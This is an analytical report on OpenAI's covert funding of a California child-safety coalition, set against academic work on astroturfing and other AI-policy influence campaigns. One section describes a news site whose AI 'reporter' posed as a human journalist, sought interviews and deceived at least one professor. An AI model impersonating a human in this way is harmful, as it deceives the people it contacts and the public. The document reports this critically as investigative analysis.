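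Lyon and Maxwell define astroturfing as a company covertly subsidising a group with similar views "to lobby when it normally would not". The group may be real and may believe everything it says, but the public is misled into thinking it cared enough to act at its own expense. Lock and Seele's definition requires more pretence, because the group that lobbyists sponsor must pose as a grassroots movement. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) discusses front groups, which sponsors usually create to hide behind, and contrasts them with ethical endorsements, for which a company turns to existing groups that the public already knows.

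These definitions suggest five questions about a campaign: who started it, who paid for it, who controlled its message, whether its supporters meant what they said, and whether it misled its audience.

### How the coalition measures up

There is little doubt that OpenAI started and paid for the campaign, since its lawyers formed the committee and it supplied all of the committee's known money. OpenAI's share was larger than the corporate share in one of Lyon and Maxwell's main examples. People for the West!, a self-described grassroots campaign for "western communities", got 96 per cent of its money in 1992 from mining companies and other corporate sponsors.

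Control is harder to establish. Wilkins describes the coalition as "founded, funded, and directed by OpenAI", and the committee hired the firms that circulated the principles. But no account identifies who drafted the principles or reports whether members had a say in anything after they joined. Common Sense Media may have had some influence. According to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, it met in February with groups that opposed the Act, and the coalition's purpose was to support the later negotiations with the legislature. OpenAI probably had the final say because it was paying for everything, though this is an inference.

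The coalition looks much better on sincerity. Its members were existing organisations, and nothing in the reports suggests that they disagreed with the principles they endorsed or shows that OpenAI paid them. Cruder campaigns script what their supporters say. Lyon and Maxwell quote a public relations executive named Davies, whose staff telephoned people, offered to write their letters and copied some out by hand on "little kitty cat stationery".

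Alloing and colleagues separate the honesty of a sponsor from the authenticity of its supporters, which helps to classify a mixed case like this one. Bell, the Canadian telecoms company, encouraged employees to praise its apps in online reviews, so both the sponsor and the supporters were misleading. Amazon openly backed a campaign against unionisation, but the tweets supposedly came from its workers and were not authentic. Friends of Glass calls itself a movement of European citizens who favour glass packaging, but a public relations agency runs it for bottle manufacturers, and its website does not make this clear. Alloing and colleagues classify its supporters as authentic because the campaign deceived them too.

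The coalition most resembles Friends of Glass. The main difference is that OpenAI had publicly backed the Act in January, which gave people who followed chatbot law a clue that it might be involved.

Whether the coalition misled people depends on the audience. It misled at least some of the nonprofits. Visitors would not have learned about OpenAI from its homepage or member list. NBC Bay Area viewers heard the company's name, but only as a partner joining the group, judging by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics summary. Legislators were better informed. Four committee chairs had received the February letter against the Act, and nobody has identified a legislator who mistook the coalition for an independent movement.

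### The case against the label

OpenAI's defenders can reasonably argue that "astroturfing" is too harsh a word. The members were real groups with their own histories, like the endorsers that Pfau and colleagues consider ethical. They signed principles that the Standard itself found fairly uncontroversial. Companies also often build coalitions. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes how large firms keep specialists in Washington who call on allies, including nonprofits, when a rule that matters to the firm is coming up.

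This argument answers the charge that the groups were insincere. It also partly answers the charge of inflated support, because if children's groups really did favour the principles, a list of fourteen did not exaggerate how many agreed. But the list did exaggerate how many had organised, since a reader would have assumed that some of the fourteen had found each other, agreed on a text and raised the money for a website and staff, when OpenAI had paid consultants to do all of it.

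Pfau and colleagues distinguish groups that already exist from groups that a sponsor creates. OpenAI created this coalition, so its members' independence does not make the coalition itself independent.

The weakest part of the case for OpenAI is the argument from common practice. Companies do commonly fund coalitions they agree with, but they can do so openly. Bertrand and colleagues note that such alliances are often covert, but this doesn't show that the secrecy is harmless. Even the public relations industry's main American professional body, the Public Relations Society of America, treats work for front groups with undisclosed sponsors as improper conduct under its ethics code.

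On balance, "astroturfing" describes the coalition but not the organisations that joined it. People who use the word only for campaigns that invent citizens would disagree. Lyon and Maxwell's definition leaves some doubt because it depends on whether the groups would have campaigned anyway. They might have signed similar principles for another organiser, but nothing suggests they were about to build their own campaign.

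### What a legislator learns from an endorsement

Under Lyon and Maxwell's model, the source of the money should matter even if every endorser is sincere. A public official has to decide how strict a rule should be. The right answer depends on how harmful a product is, which she doesn't know, and she considers low and high harm equally likely. The company can't help her, because it wants a lenient rule in both cases and so would tell her the same thing.

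An interest group that cares about the harm can help an official judge how serious it is, even if the group leans towards leniency, as long as lobbying costs money. If the harm is low, the group thinks a strict rule would be a bad mistake and spends money to prevent it. If the harm is high, the group has less to gain from leniency and doesn't lobby. The official can therefore infer the level of harm from whether the group lobbies. If lobbying were free, a strongly biased group would always lobby, and the official would learn nothing from it.

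Now suppose that when the company knows harm is high, it secretly covers the group's costs, so the group lobbies whether harm is high or low. If the official realises that this happens but cannot tell when, she can no longer learn anything from the group's lobbying and settles for a rule in the middle. Say the right strictness is 2 when harm is low and 8 when it is high. She chooses 5 each time and is always wrong by 3. The company gains when harm is high, because it gets a 5 instead of an 8, but it loses when harm is low, because even an honest endorsement can no longer get it a 2.

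A second example, with invented numbers, shows how much an endorsement should change a legislator's opinion of a bill. At first, she thinks a children's chatbot bill has a 50 per cent chance of being adequate, meaning strong enough. She knows that a certain kind of group, when it pays for its own campaign, endorses 80 of every 100 adequate bills and 20 of every 100 inadequate ones. Of every 100 endorsements, 80 are therefore for adequate bills, so an endorsement should raise her estimate to 80 per cent.

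When a company pays for the campaign, the group can be less selective. Suppose it then endorses 90 of every 100 adequate bills and 60 of every 100 inadequate ones. Only 90 of those 150 endorsements are for adequate bills, so her estimate should rise to just 60 per cent.

If nobody tells her who paid, she will make one of two mistakes. She may assume that the group funded itself and put the chance that the bill is adequate at 80 per cent. Or she may suspect that companies fund half of all such campaigns and use the average endorsement rates for both kinds of group. Those are 85 of 100 adequate bills and 40 of 100 inadequate ones, so 85 of every 125 endorsed bills are adequate, and she will put the chance at 68 per cent.

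| Who paid for the campaign | Estimate with disclosure | Without disclosure, if she is trusting | Without disclosure, if she is suspicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The group | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| A company | 60% | 80% | 68% |

The trusting legislator overrates the company-funded endorsement by 20 points. The suspicious legislator overrates it by 8 points and underrates the independent group by 12. Secret funding can therefore harm nonprofits that had nothing to do with it, because a legislator who has been fooled before can't tell them apart from the secretly funded ones.

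### How well the model fits California

The model applies even if the company doesn't pay the nonprofits directly. Lyon and Maxwell point out that the subsidy often consists of a public relations firm's telephones and staff. OpenAI paid for consultants, a website and the work of bringing groups together, expenses that usually stop small charities from running a campaign.

A nonprofit that signs a page of vague principles spends perhaps an hour on it and risks a little of its reputation. Under the model, a legislator would learn little from such a signature even if no company were involved. This is a problem for the defence that the principles were uncontroversial, because if nearly every children's group would sign them, a list of those that did is poor evidence for any particular bill. The list would have been useful to OpenAI mostly because it made the campaign look like one that children's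 groups had built themselves.

In the model, the group also knows it is taking the company's money and can ask for more. Some of the coalition's members did not know OpenAI was involved, so they could not ask for anything in return, such as a promise to support stronger rights to sue.

California's legislators also heard from the Act's opponents. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that astroturfing may still work when groups oppose each other, because an official who sees both sides lobbying may compromise between them. But in California, opponents such as EPIC went beyond lobbying and repeatedly named OpenAI as the company behind the Act, which gave legislators some of the information that the coalition left off its website.

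Lyon and Maxwell conclude that officials would be better off if companies had to disclose what they spend on astroturfing. Officials could investigate lobbyists themselves, but that costs money and they can check only some lobbyists. Disclosure still leaves a company with other options, such as what Lyon and Maxwell call the "bear hug", in which a company openly pays an opposing group to change its lobbying. An official who knows about the payment still loses the information the group would otherwise have given her.

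OpenAI's January partnership with Common Sense Media resembled a bear hug in that it openly turned an opponent into an ally. But a bear hug requires payment, and there is no evidence that OpenAI paid Common Sense Media to agree. The partnership's effect on legislators was still similar to a bear hug's. In 2025 they could treat Common Sense Media's support for a bill as a sign that the bill was tough on chatbot companies, but after January they had to take into account its alliance with one of those companies.

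### Does hidden sponsorship change minds?

Pfau and colleagues tested how 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest responded to front groups. They used three real groups whose names suggested support for protecting wetlands, improving Medicare's coverage of prescription drugs and reducing litter, though each opposed government action on its issue. In the first week, the students rated the issue, the front group and one of its corporate sponsors. In the second, 116 of them read a general warning about front groups and the other 88 read an unrelated article. All the students read a message from the front group in the third week and a news story exposing it in the fourth.

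| Average rating on a seven-point scale | At the start | After the front group's message | After exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The front group's message reduced support for government action by about a quarter of a point, and exposing the group reversed most of that. It also left the group and its sponsor less credible than they were at the start. The early warning helped a little. After the message, students who had read the warning averaged 5.45 on support, compared with 5.13 for the others.

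The front group's message may not have caused the initial drop, because every student read it and there was no comparison group. The researchers had also assigned students to issues on which they already favoured government action, and people chosen for high scores tend to score somewhat lower the next time anyway. The later recovery makes it only slightly more likely that the message had an effect.

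OpenAI probably faces a weaker form of the backlash seen in the experiment. The experiment's news stories revealed that a group with a green or generous name was working against the cause it appeared to support, whereas OpenAI did want a children's chatbot law, though a milder one than its critics wanted. Still, the two groups that resigned from the coalition did so after learning who was paying, which fits the pattern. The study is less informative about legislators, who have staff to research such groups and hear from lobbyists every day.

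Studies in this field often recruit students. DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* describes an experiment in which Charles Cho and colleagues built mock astroturf and grassroots websites about global warming and also recruited more than 200 undergraduates. DeSmog notes that few researchers had tested whether astroturfing works at all.

Lock and Seele studied the sponsor's reputation instead, using short written scenarios. Participants considered an organisation that astroturfs barely trustworthy, and trusted it even less if they thought it did so often. This matters for OpenAI because Lehane had given public trust as a reason for the January deal. Walker and Le (2022), in *Poisoning the Well*, argue that astroturfing also harms trust in advocacy organisations, as happens to the independent group in the example of the suspicious legislator.

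### Does corporate money change what nonprofits tell the government?

The largest body of evidence on nonprofits and corporate money comes from Bertrand and colleagues, who studied the comments that organisations send to American federal agencies about proposed rules. They matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from corporate foundations. Their sample has 892 large companies, which commented on 5,438 rules, and 11,002 nonprofits that had received at least one grant from a corporate foundation.

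A nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money the year before. This figure comes from comparing the same company and nonprofit at different times, so a lasting interest in the same subjects cannot explain it. The nonprofit's comments also resembled the company's more closely after a gift. When a nonprofit the company's foundation had recently funded commented on a rule, the agency's explanation of the final version was closer in wording to the company's own comment.

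Nonprofits may be changing what they say in return for money, which Bertrand and colleagues call "comments for sale". A milder reading is that the company finds nonprofits that already agree with it on a rule and gives them the means to speak up. Nonprofits' comments resemble the company's more closely after a gift, which counts somewhat against the milder reading, because the company would have to time its gifts to moments when a grantee happened to agree with it. The researchers accept that such timing is possible.

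On the present evidence, neither the harsher reading nor the 76 per cent figure applies to the coalition. Both concern gifts to nonprofits, and no report shows that OpenAI gave money to the coalition's members. The study is also about federal regulators, who must consider the comments they receive, whereas California's legislators can ignore an endorsement.

The milder reading applies better to OpenAI's coalition. Bertrand and colleagues argue that officials can be misled even if no nonprofit changes its opinion, because a company funds only the groups whose views suit it and officials don't know that it has chosen them. They quote an internal email in which a Monsanto executive, discussing outside advocates for the company's weedkiller Roundup, wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background". They also cite research by Lorenz, which found that bills in Congress between 2005 and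 2014 were more likely to get a committee hearing if they had support from a diverse set of interests, while the number of supporters made no difference.

If California's committees work in a similar way, fourteen child safety groups were more useful to OpenAI than fourteen technology companies would have been. OpenAI could benefit without changing any group's opinion, by paying to bring together groups that already agreed with its principles. Groups that wanted families to be able to sue had to pay for their own campaign.

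## How does the case compare with other influence campaigns over AI law?

Several people who follow AI policy saw the Standard report as part of a pattern, including Shakeel Hashim, editor of the publication Transformer, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. In an article three weeks later, Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, listed the coalition among OpenAI's alleged astroturfing efforts. The article also connected an AI-written news site to consultants for a political group that OpenAI's president had funded.

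A pattern is hard to establish because these campaigns had different funders and OpenAI denies any part in some of them. Meta and some groups that want stricter AI laws have also backed campaigns whose funding was hard to trace. A fair comparison has to cover, for each campaign, who paid, what kind of organisation handled the money, who spoke in public, and what outsiders could find out at the time.

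### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, opposes regulation that it thinks would constrain AI. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums from people and companies, as long as it spends the money independently of candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, used FEC filings to trace $125 million in funding for Leading the Future's network. The money came from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. The Brockmans gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

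The donors are therefore public, but the ads reveal little about them. Leading the Future had spent about $52 million by early November 2026, including $40 million split equally between two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican ones. Think Big praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while American Mission called a candidate in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI. A voter could have traced the money through the filings, but only if they already suspected that an AI group was involved.

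The network had a reason to avoid the subject. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, cites a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in three states. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped the campaign. A rival super PAC that wants tougher AI rules commissioned the poll, so there is reason for some caution about the exact figure.

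Leading the Future discloses less about the firms it pays than about its donors. American Mission has reported paying $17.4 million to one new Delaware company, and Think Big has paid $21.3 million to another, for work ranging from making ads to placing them. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that these companies might be hiding the true contractors. Leading the Future has called its tactics legal. The FEC lacks the quorum it needs to act on the complaint, so a ruling may take a long time.

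### Is Leading the Future acting for OpenAI?

Johnston calls Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", but the filings show donations from the Brockmans, not the company. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) also names OpenAI among the companies and individuals that together gave more than $180 million to AI super PACs and groups that hide their donors. OpenAI had said in June that it had never given money to a super PAC and that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity.

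That statement came after OpenAI employees had complained. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. Lehane had advised on setting it up. OpenAI says he was consulted at the start and is not involved now. Transformer also reports that people in AI policy circles believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, though that is weak evidence that it is true.

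Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. In a text message to Transformer on 3 May, he said the project had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with the super PAC's leaders and not with Build American AI. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

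These accounts may conflict less than they seem. Leamer said that Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so the Brockmans' money could have reached Build American AI without a direct donation. Leamer may also have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. But that wouldn't explain the remark about corporate funders having a say. Outsiders can't check because Build American AI doesn't have to disclose its donors.

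OpenAI's broadest denial is the hardest to accept. According to Obsolete, the company told WIRED that it had "not provided funding or any other support" to either group. Lehane's advice looks like some kind of support, even if he gave it only at the beginning.

Transformer also points to changes in policy. After OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a strict Illinois bill, Build American AI endorsed it too, while another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. This is consistent with Leamer's account that the funders have influence, but a super PAC could also have changed its position because it noticed how unpopular that position was.

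### Influencers and anonymous accounts

Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can campaign on policy without naming its donors. In spring 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that it had used outside firms to cultivate left-leaning influencers. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) highlighted the story and stressed that the ads did not disclose who had funded them. In June, days after OpenAI's statement against astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

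These episodes are more like the coalition's March emails than the super PAC's television-style advertising is. Voters watching a political ad know that somebody paid for it, but people reading a post from a lifestyle influencer or an anonymous account may think it is one person's opinion, much as the nonprofits thought the emails came from a community campaign.

Another difference is that state records tie OpenAI itself to the coalition, while the evidence links the influencers and the accounts to Build American AI and its vendors. Nobody has shown that OpenAI ordered or paid for the influencers or the accounts.

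### The news site written by AI

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" of The Wire by Acutus, a news site. Calvin forwarded it to Johnston, who concluded that Chen was almost certainly software and that the site had no human reporters. Johnston published the findings on 24 April as *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* in Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication.

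The evidence that AI wrote most of the site is strong. Johnston ran its 94 articles through a program that detects AI-generated text, which classed 69 per cent as wholly AI-generated and another 28 per cent as partly so. Such programs can be wrong, but the site's public code is further evidence. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", instructions for an "AI interviewer" and, for some articles, a record of the AI's original wording. The site published 42 of the articles even though its automatic reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

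At least one person, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, was deceived. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a production of "independent journalists". PauseAI is a group that campaigns to pause AI development. Its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an email the group received from Chen in February.

Johnston's account of who ran the site is plausible but less certain. Only four posts on X had linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Many of the site's articles favoured the interests of Novus's clients, such as the drug industry's trade association, and one article quoted Hynes as an expert.

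Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. About 15 per cent of the site's articles, or roughly 14, dealt with AI, often making the same arguments as the super PAC. But Johnston found no payment, contract or instruction from Leading the Future, and Targeted Victory has other clients who might want such articles.

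Johnston's headline said that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site. The article said in one place that the super PAC "may be using" the site and in another that OpenAI appeared to be funding it through super PACs and public relations firms. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the connections to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". The Tech Oversight Project went beyond what Johnston found when it wrote that the research had exposed Leading the Future as being behind the site.

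Leading the Future and OpenAI distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). In August the site was still online but had published nothing since the story broke.

Johnston is also a party to the wider dispute. Briefly's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes him as the Midas Project's founder and only employee in 2025, when it published The OpenAI Files, a critical 50-page report on the company's change from nonprofit to moneymaking business. OpenAI had also served him with a subpoena. The website's code is still just as revealing, and readers could inspect it for themselves, but his involvement is a reason to be careful with the inferences. He did not say in his article who funds the Midas Project. A reader complained about this in a comment, fairly, since the article was about hidden sponsors.

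### OpenAI's own demands for disclosure

OpenAI has used subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to press its critics to reveal who funds them. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). It issued them as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued to challenge its restructuring into a more conventional company.

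Encode AI had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduced the subpoena's nine requests. The fifth was for documents showing every funder of Encode AI, with the amount and date of each gift. The seventh was for all documents and communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency at large AI developers that Encode AI supported and Newsom later signed.

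Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said OpenAI made the demand because Encode AI had quickly sided with Musk without fully disclosing its own funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode AI was working with OpenAI's commercial rivals. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. When people objected that the seventh request was too broad, Kwon answered that lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate.

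The question about Musk was reasonable, because his money could have explained why a small policy group had joined the case. Calvin said that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode AI, but allowed that a request limited to its funders and its contacts with Musk might arguably have been made in good faith. The seventh request is harder to defend, because it covered Encode AI's communications about a pending bill whether or not they involved Musk. Calvin also said that OpenAI never replied to his formal objection, which doesn't fit well with Kwon's account of lawyers narrowing the wording together. Kwon said that the lawyers had been civil to each other and that Encode AI had refused to answer some requests.

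OpenAI had a weaker case for subpoenaing Johnston, since neither he nor the Midas Project had taken part in the lawsuit. It asked for all of the Midas Project's funding sources and for documents about OpenAI's own governance. Kwon explained the subpoena by saying that the Midas Project had campaigned against the restructuring, which Musk also opposed, but many people opposed it for their own reasons. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a large charitable grant maker. Robert Ross, who had served on a commission OpenAI set up to advise it on philanthropy, called the subpoenas "distressing" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

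OpenAI then raised a similar question about ballot measures that Alexander Oldham had proposed in California, filing a sworn complaint with the FPPC to find out who was behind them. One measure would have created a state commission that could limit the expansion of AI systems if a company's safety plan was inadequate. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* records that Oldham filed it on 1 December 2025, four days before OpenAI's lawyer filed the company's first chatbot initiative. The state cleared Oldham's measure for signatures on 5 February, and he withdrew it on 26 February. The withdrawal doesn't show whether anyone else was backing him.

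Critics accuse OpenAI of inconsistency, because it demanded its opponents' donor lists while its own consultants were recruiting children's groups without naming the company. OpenAI can partly answer this charge, because its committee told the state who its sponsor was and so followed the kind of rule OpenAI wanted the FPPC to enforce. By that measure, it was more open than a nonprofit that lawfully keeps its donors private.

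Kwon's own reasoning makes the charge more convincing. He argued that when an organisation enters a public dispute, it is fair to ask who is funding it. A children's charity considering the March email had the same reason to ask, but it could not issue a subpoena to find out.

### Meta and age verification

The closest parallel to the coalition may be the Digital Childhood Alliance, which campaigns for laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta was helping to fund it. Such laws would put much of the work on Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, and less on Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook.

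Both campaigns presented child safety groups as their public face while a technology company with a stake in the rules provided the funding. The public learned of the funding mainly from journalists in both cases. The legal position differs because OpenAI's role was in California's campaign finance records from January, while the report about Meta relied on people who knew about the funding. Meta's reported funding of the alliance does not mean that it funded the groups that joined, and the same is true of OpenAI and its coalition.

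### Money on the side of regulation

Supporters of stricter AI laws also have wealthy backers. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that two former members of Congress founded in 2025, supports AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future. In an announcement on 12 February 2026, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, disclosed a $20 million donation to the group and listed the policies it hoped to promote (Anthropic, 2026).

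Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said then that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate, a condition the February announcement had not mentioned. Public First Action also supports three super PACs. According to Koltai's figures, it gave them a total of $24.3 million, most of it to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans.

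Public First Action could follow Anthropic's condition exactly and still spend more on elections because of the donation. Suppose the group has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If Anthropic adds $20 million for education only, the group can move $20 million of the other donors' money from education to elections. It would then spend $50 million on elections, none of it from Anthropic. Nothing published shows whether Public First Action has done this.

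Public First Action's donors other than Anthropic are mostly unknown. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's figure at the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, so about $60 million had come from elsewhere. The super PACs that Public First Action funds must report its contributions, but it doesn't have to disclose its own donors. Leading the Future's main super PAC is more open about its funding, since its filings name the Brockmans and the investors directly.

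Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that Public First's network and its rival both varied their stance on Trump to suit their audiences, and both often left AI out of their ads altogether. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York.

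Executives on this side have given personally too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, donated $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May. The donation became public in mid-July, when the FEC released the filings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). If the Brockmans' donations are treated as OpenAI's, Amodei's should be treated as Anthropic's. But Anthropic also gave $40 million under its own name, while OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs.

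The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which fought OpenAI's restructuring in California, has been less open than any of these groups, keeping its backers anonymous. That doesn't show that a competitor is paying for it, since people may have good reasons to avoid a fight with OpenAI, particularly after the subpoenas. But a legislator couldn't learn who funds the group from its name, just as they couldn't learn of OpenAI's funding from the child safety coalition's name, and there is no filing like O'Leary's to look up.

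### Funding announced from the start

OpenAI has also openly committed money to work on children's safety. In November 2026 it signed a charter on AI and children at the Paris Peace Forum and pledged $2 million to help an international research network develop tools to measure AI's risks and benefits for children. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* says that research teams keep control of their conclusions and that the findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive.

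Those terms deal with the most obvious risk, that a company will bury results it dislikes, but a funder can still influence a field more subtly by choosing which questions to pay for. Critics had already accused OpenAI of "grantwashing" in late 2025 over a separate $2 million programme for research on AI's harms. They argued that such grants could give researchers a conflict of interest while leaving the largest risks unaddressed. OpenAI's November announcement also restated the kind of child safety law it wants, so the pledge helps its political case.

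Still, a researcher offered this money knows its source and can read the terms before accepting it. Other scientists, and legislators who later see the results, can also take the source into account. The nonprofits that received the March emails did not know that OpenAI was funding the coalition, so they could not take that into account when deciding how to respond.

### What the comparison shows about disclosure

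| Campaign | Who paid | Legal form | Who spoke in public | What outsiders could learn, and when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The coalition | OpenAI | California ballot measure committee | Child safety groups | OpenAI named in a state filing in January 2026, but not in the March emails |
| Leading the Future | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Super PAC | Two affiliated super PACs | Donors in regular FEC filings; many contractors still unknown |
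| Build American AI | Leading the Future, according to Leamer | 501(c)(4) | Its staff, influencers and anonymous accounts | No donor list; journalists revealed the influencer campaign in spring 2026 |
| The Wire by Acutus | Unknown | Unknown | A fictitious reporter | Probable operator identified by Johnston in April 2026 |
| Digital Childhood Alliance | Meta, in part, according to Bloomberg | Advocacy group | Child safety groups | Meta's role reported in July 2025 |
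| Public First Action | Anthropic and mostly unnamed others | 501(c)(4) | Former members of Congress and three super PACs | Anthropic's gifts announced when made; no full donor list |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Unknown | Advocacy group | The group itself | Backers still anonymous |
| Research on AI and children | OpenAI | Research pledge | Researchers | Funder and terms announced in November 2026 |

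How much a campaign discloses about its donors depends more on its legal form than on its position on regulation. The super PACs on both sides report their donors, while the 501(c)(4)s on both sides can keep theirs private. Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action, though the law did not require it to, but this did not disclose who gave the rest of the group's money.

This weakens the idea that hidden funding is unique to OpenAI. The pattern that Hashim and Wildeford saw is also only partly documented. The coalition is the only one of these cases in which public records show that OpenAI itself paid for a campaign that left its name out of messages to possible supporters. OpenAI's president is on record as a donor to Leading the Future, but the company's role in it is still disputed, and nobody has traced money from either of them to Acutus.

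The coalition was one of the more open campaigns judged by public records, but it compares badly on what it told the people it approached. Voters can ignore a misleading ad, but the nonprofits were putting their own names to the campaign.

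## What did California enact, and how far did it follow OpenAI's terms?

Steve Padilla introduced SB 1119, a bill on children and chatbots, a month before the coalition launched on 17 March 2026, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. It keeps much of the Act's structure, including risk assessments, parental controls and outside audits. But it lets families sue over many of its new rules, which the Act would not have done, and legislators can change it by majority vote.

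### How the bill changed between February and September

No senator voted against SB 1119 at any stage. It passed two policy committees in April and the full Senate by 39 to 0 on 19 May, as LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records. Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan carried an identical bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly and became authors of SB 1119 alongside Padilla. Adam Raine's mother, Maria, testified for both bills, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026).

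The bill had its main features by 25 March, when Padilla first amended it. That version included yearly risk assessments, independent audits and a right for families to sue, according to the legislature's summary in a CalMatters database (CalMatters, 2026).

Two smaller rounds of amendments followed. On 28 April legislators limited the risk assessment to harm to children, after industry groups complained that parts of the bill seemed to cover adults. On 25 June the only change in the legislature's summary was a definition of "operator", the company that has to comply. The bill was still strict when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) described it a week later. It would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them, and to alert a parent with a linked account within 12 hours if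 the child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. Families could have sought punitive damages in addition to compensation.

On 17 August, legislators added a general duty to the bill to ensure that a chatbot did not pose "an unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor, which could have covered dangers that the specific rules missed. On 28 August they removed it, along with the punitive damages and a requirement for auditors to send their full reports to the attorney general.

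Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that the 28 August changes also narrowed when families could sue, and that Sam Altman had tried to lobby Newsom before the bill passed. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly the week before. It is unclear whether Altman's attempt affected the text. Trade groups had been complaining about the punitive damages since at least July, so legislators had heard the same request from others.

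The Assembly passed the final version 64 to 4 on 31 August, and the Senate accepted the changes that day. Newsom signed it together with a law to keep teenagers off "addictive" social media (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

### What companies must do

SB 1119 borrows SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The Assembly committee's staff thought general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini could meet it. A company that bars children avoids most of the duties but must still determine its users' ages and publicly explain how.

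A company must first determine which users are children from the age signal that devices and app stores will send under the Digital Age Assurance Act. A parent setting up a phone for a child enters the child's age, and apps receive only the age bracket. If a company can't determine a user's age this way, it must use the method in another state law. A company can skip determining ages if it gives every user the children's protections. The signal depends on the age someone entered, so a child who borrows a parent's phone may appear to be an adult.

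Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the company must assess the risk of "covered harm" to children and take reasonable steps to reduce it. Covered harm includes physical and financial harm, highly offensive invasions of privacy, unlawful discrimination and severe psychological harm that a company could reasonably foresee.

By default, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Push notifications are off, and the chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can change these settings. Users aged 16 and 17 can have memory on by default if the company has effective safeguards to keep it from weakening other protections. Parents can block access entirely for a child under 16.

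Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing certain things with a child. These include:

- encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol use
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
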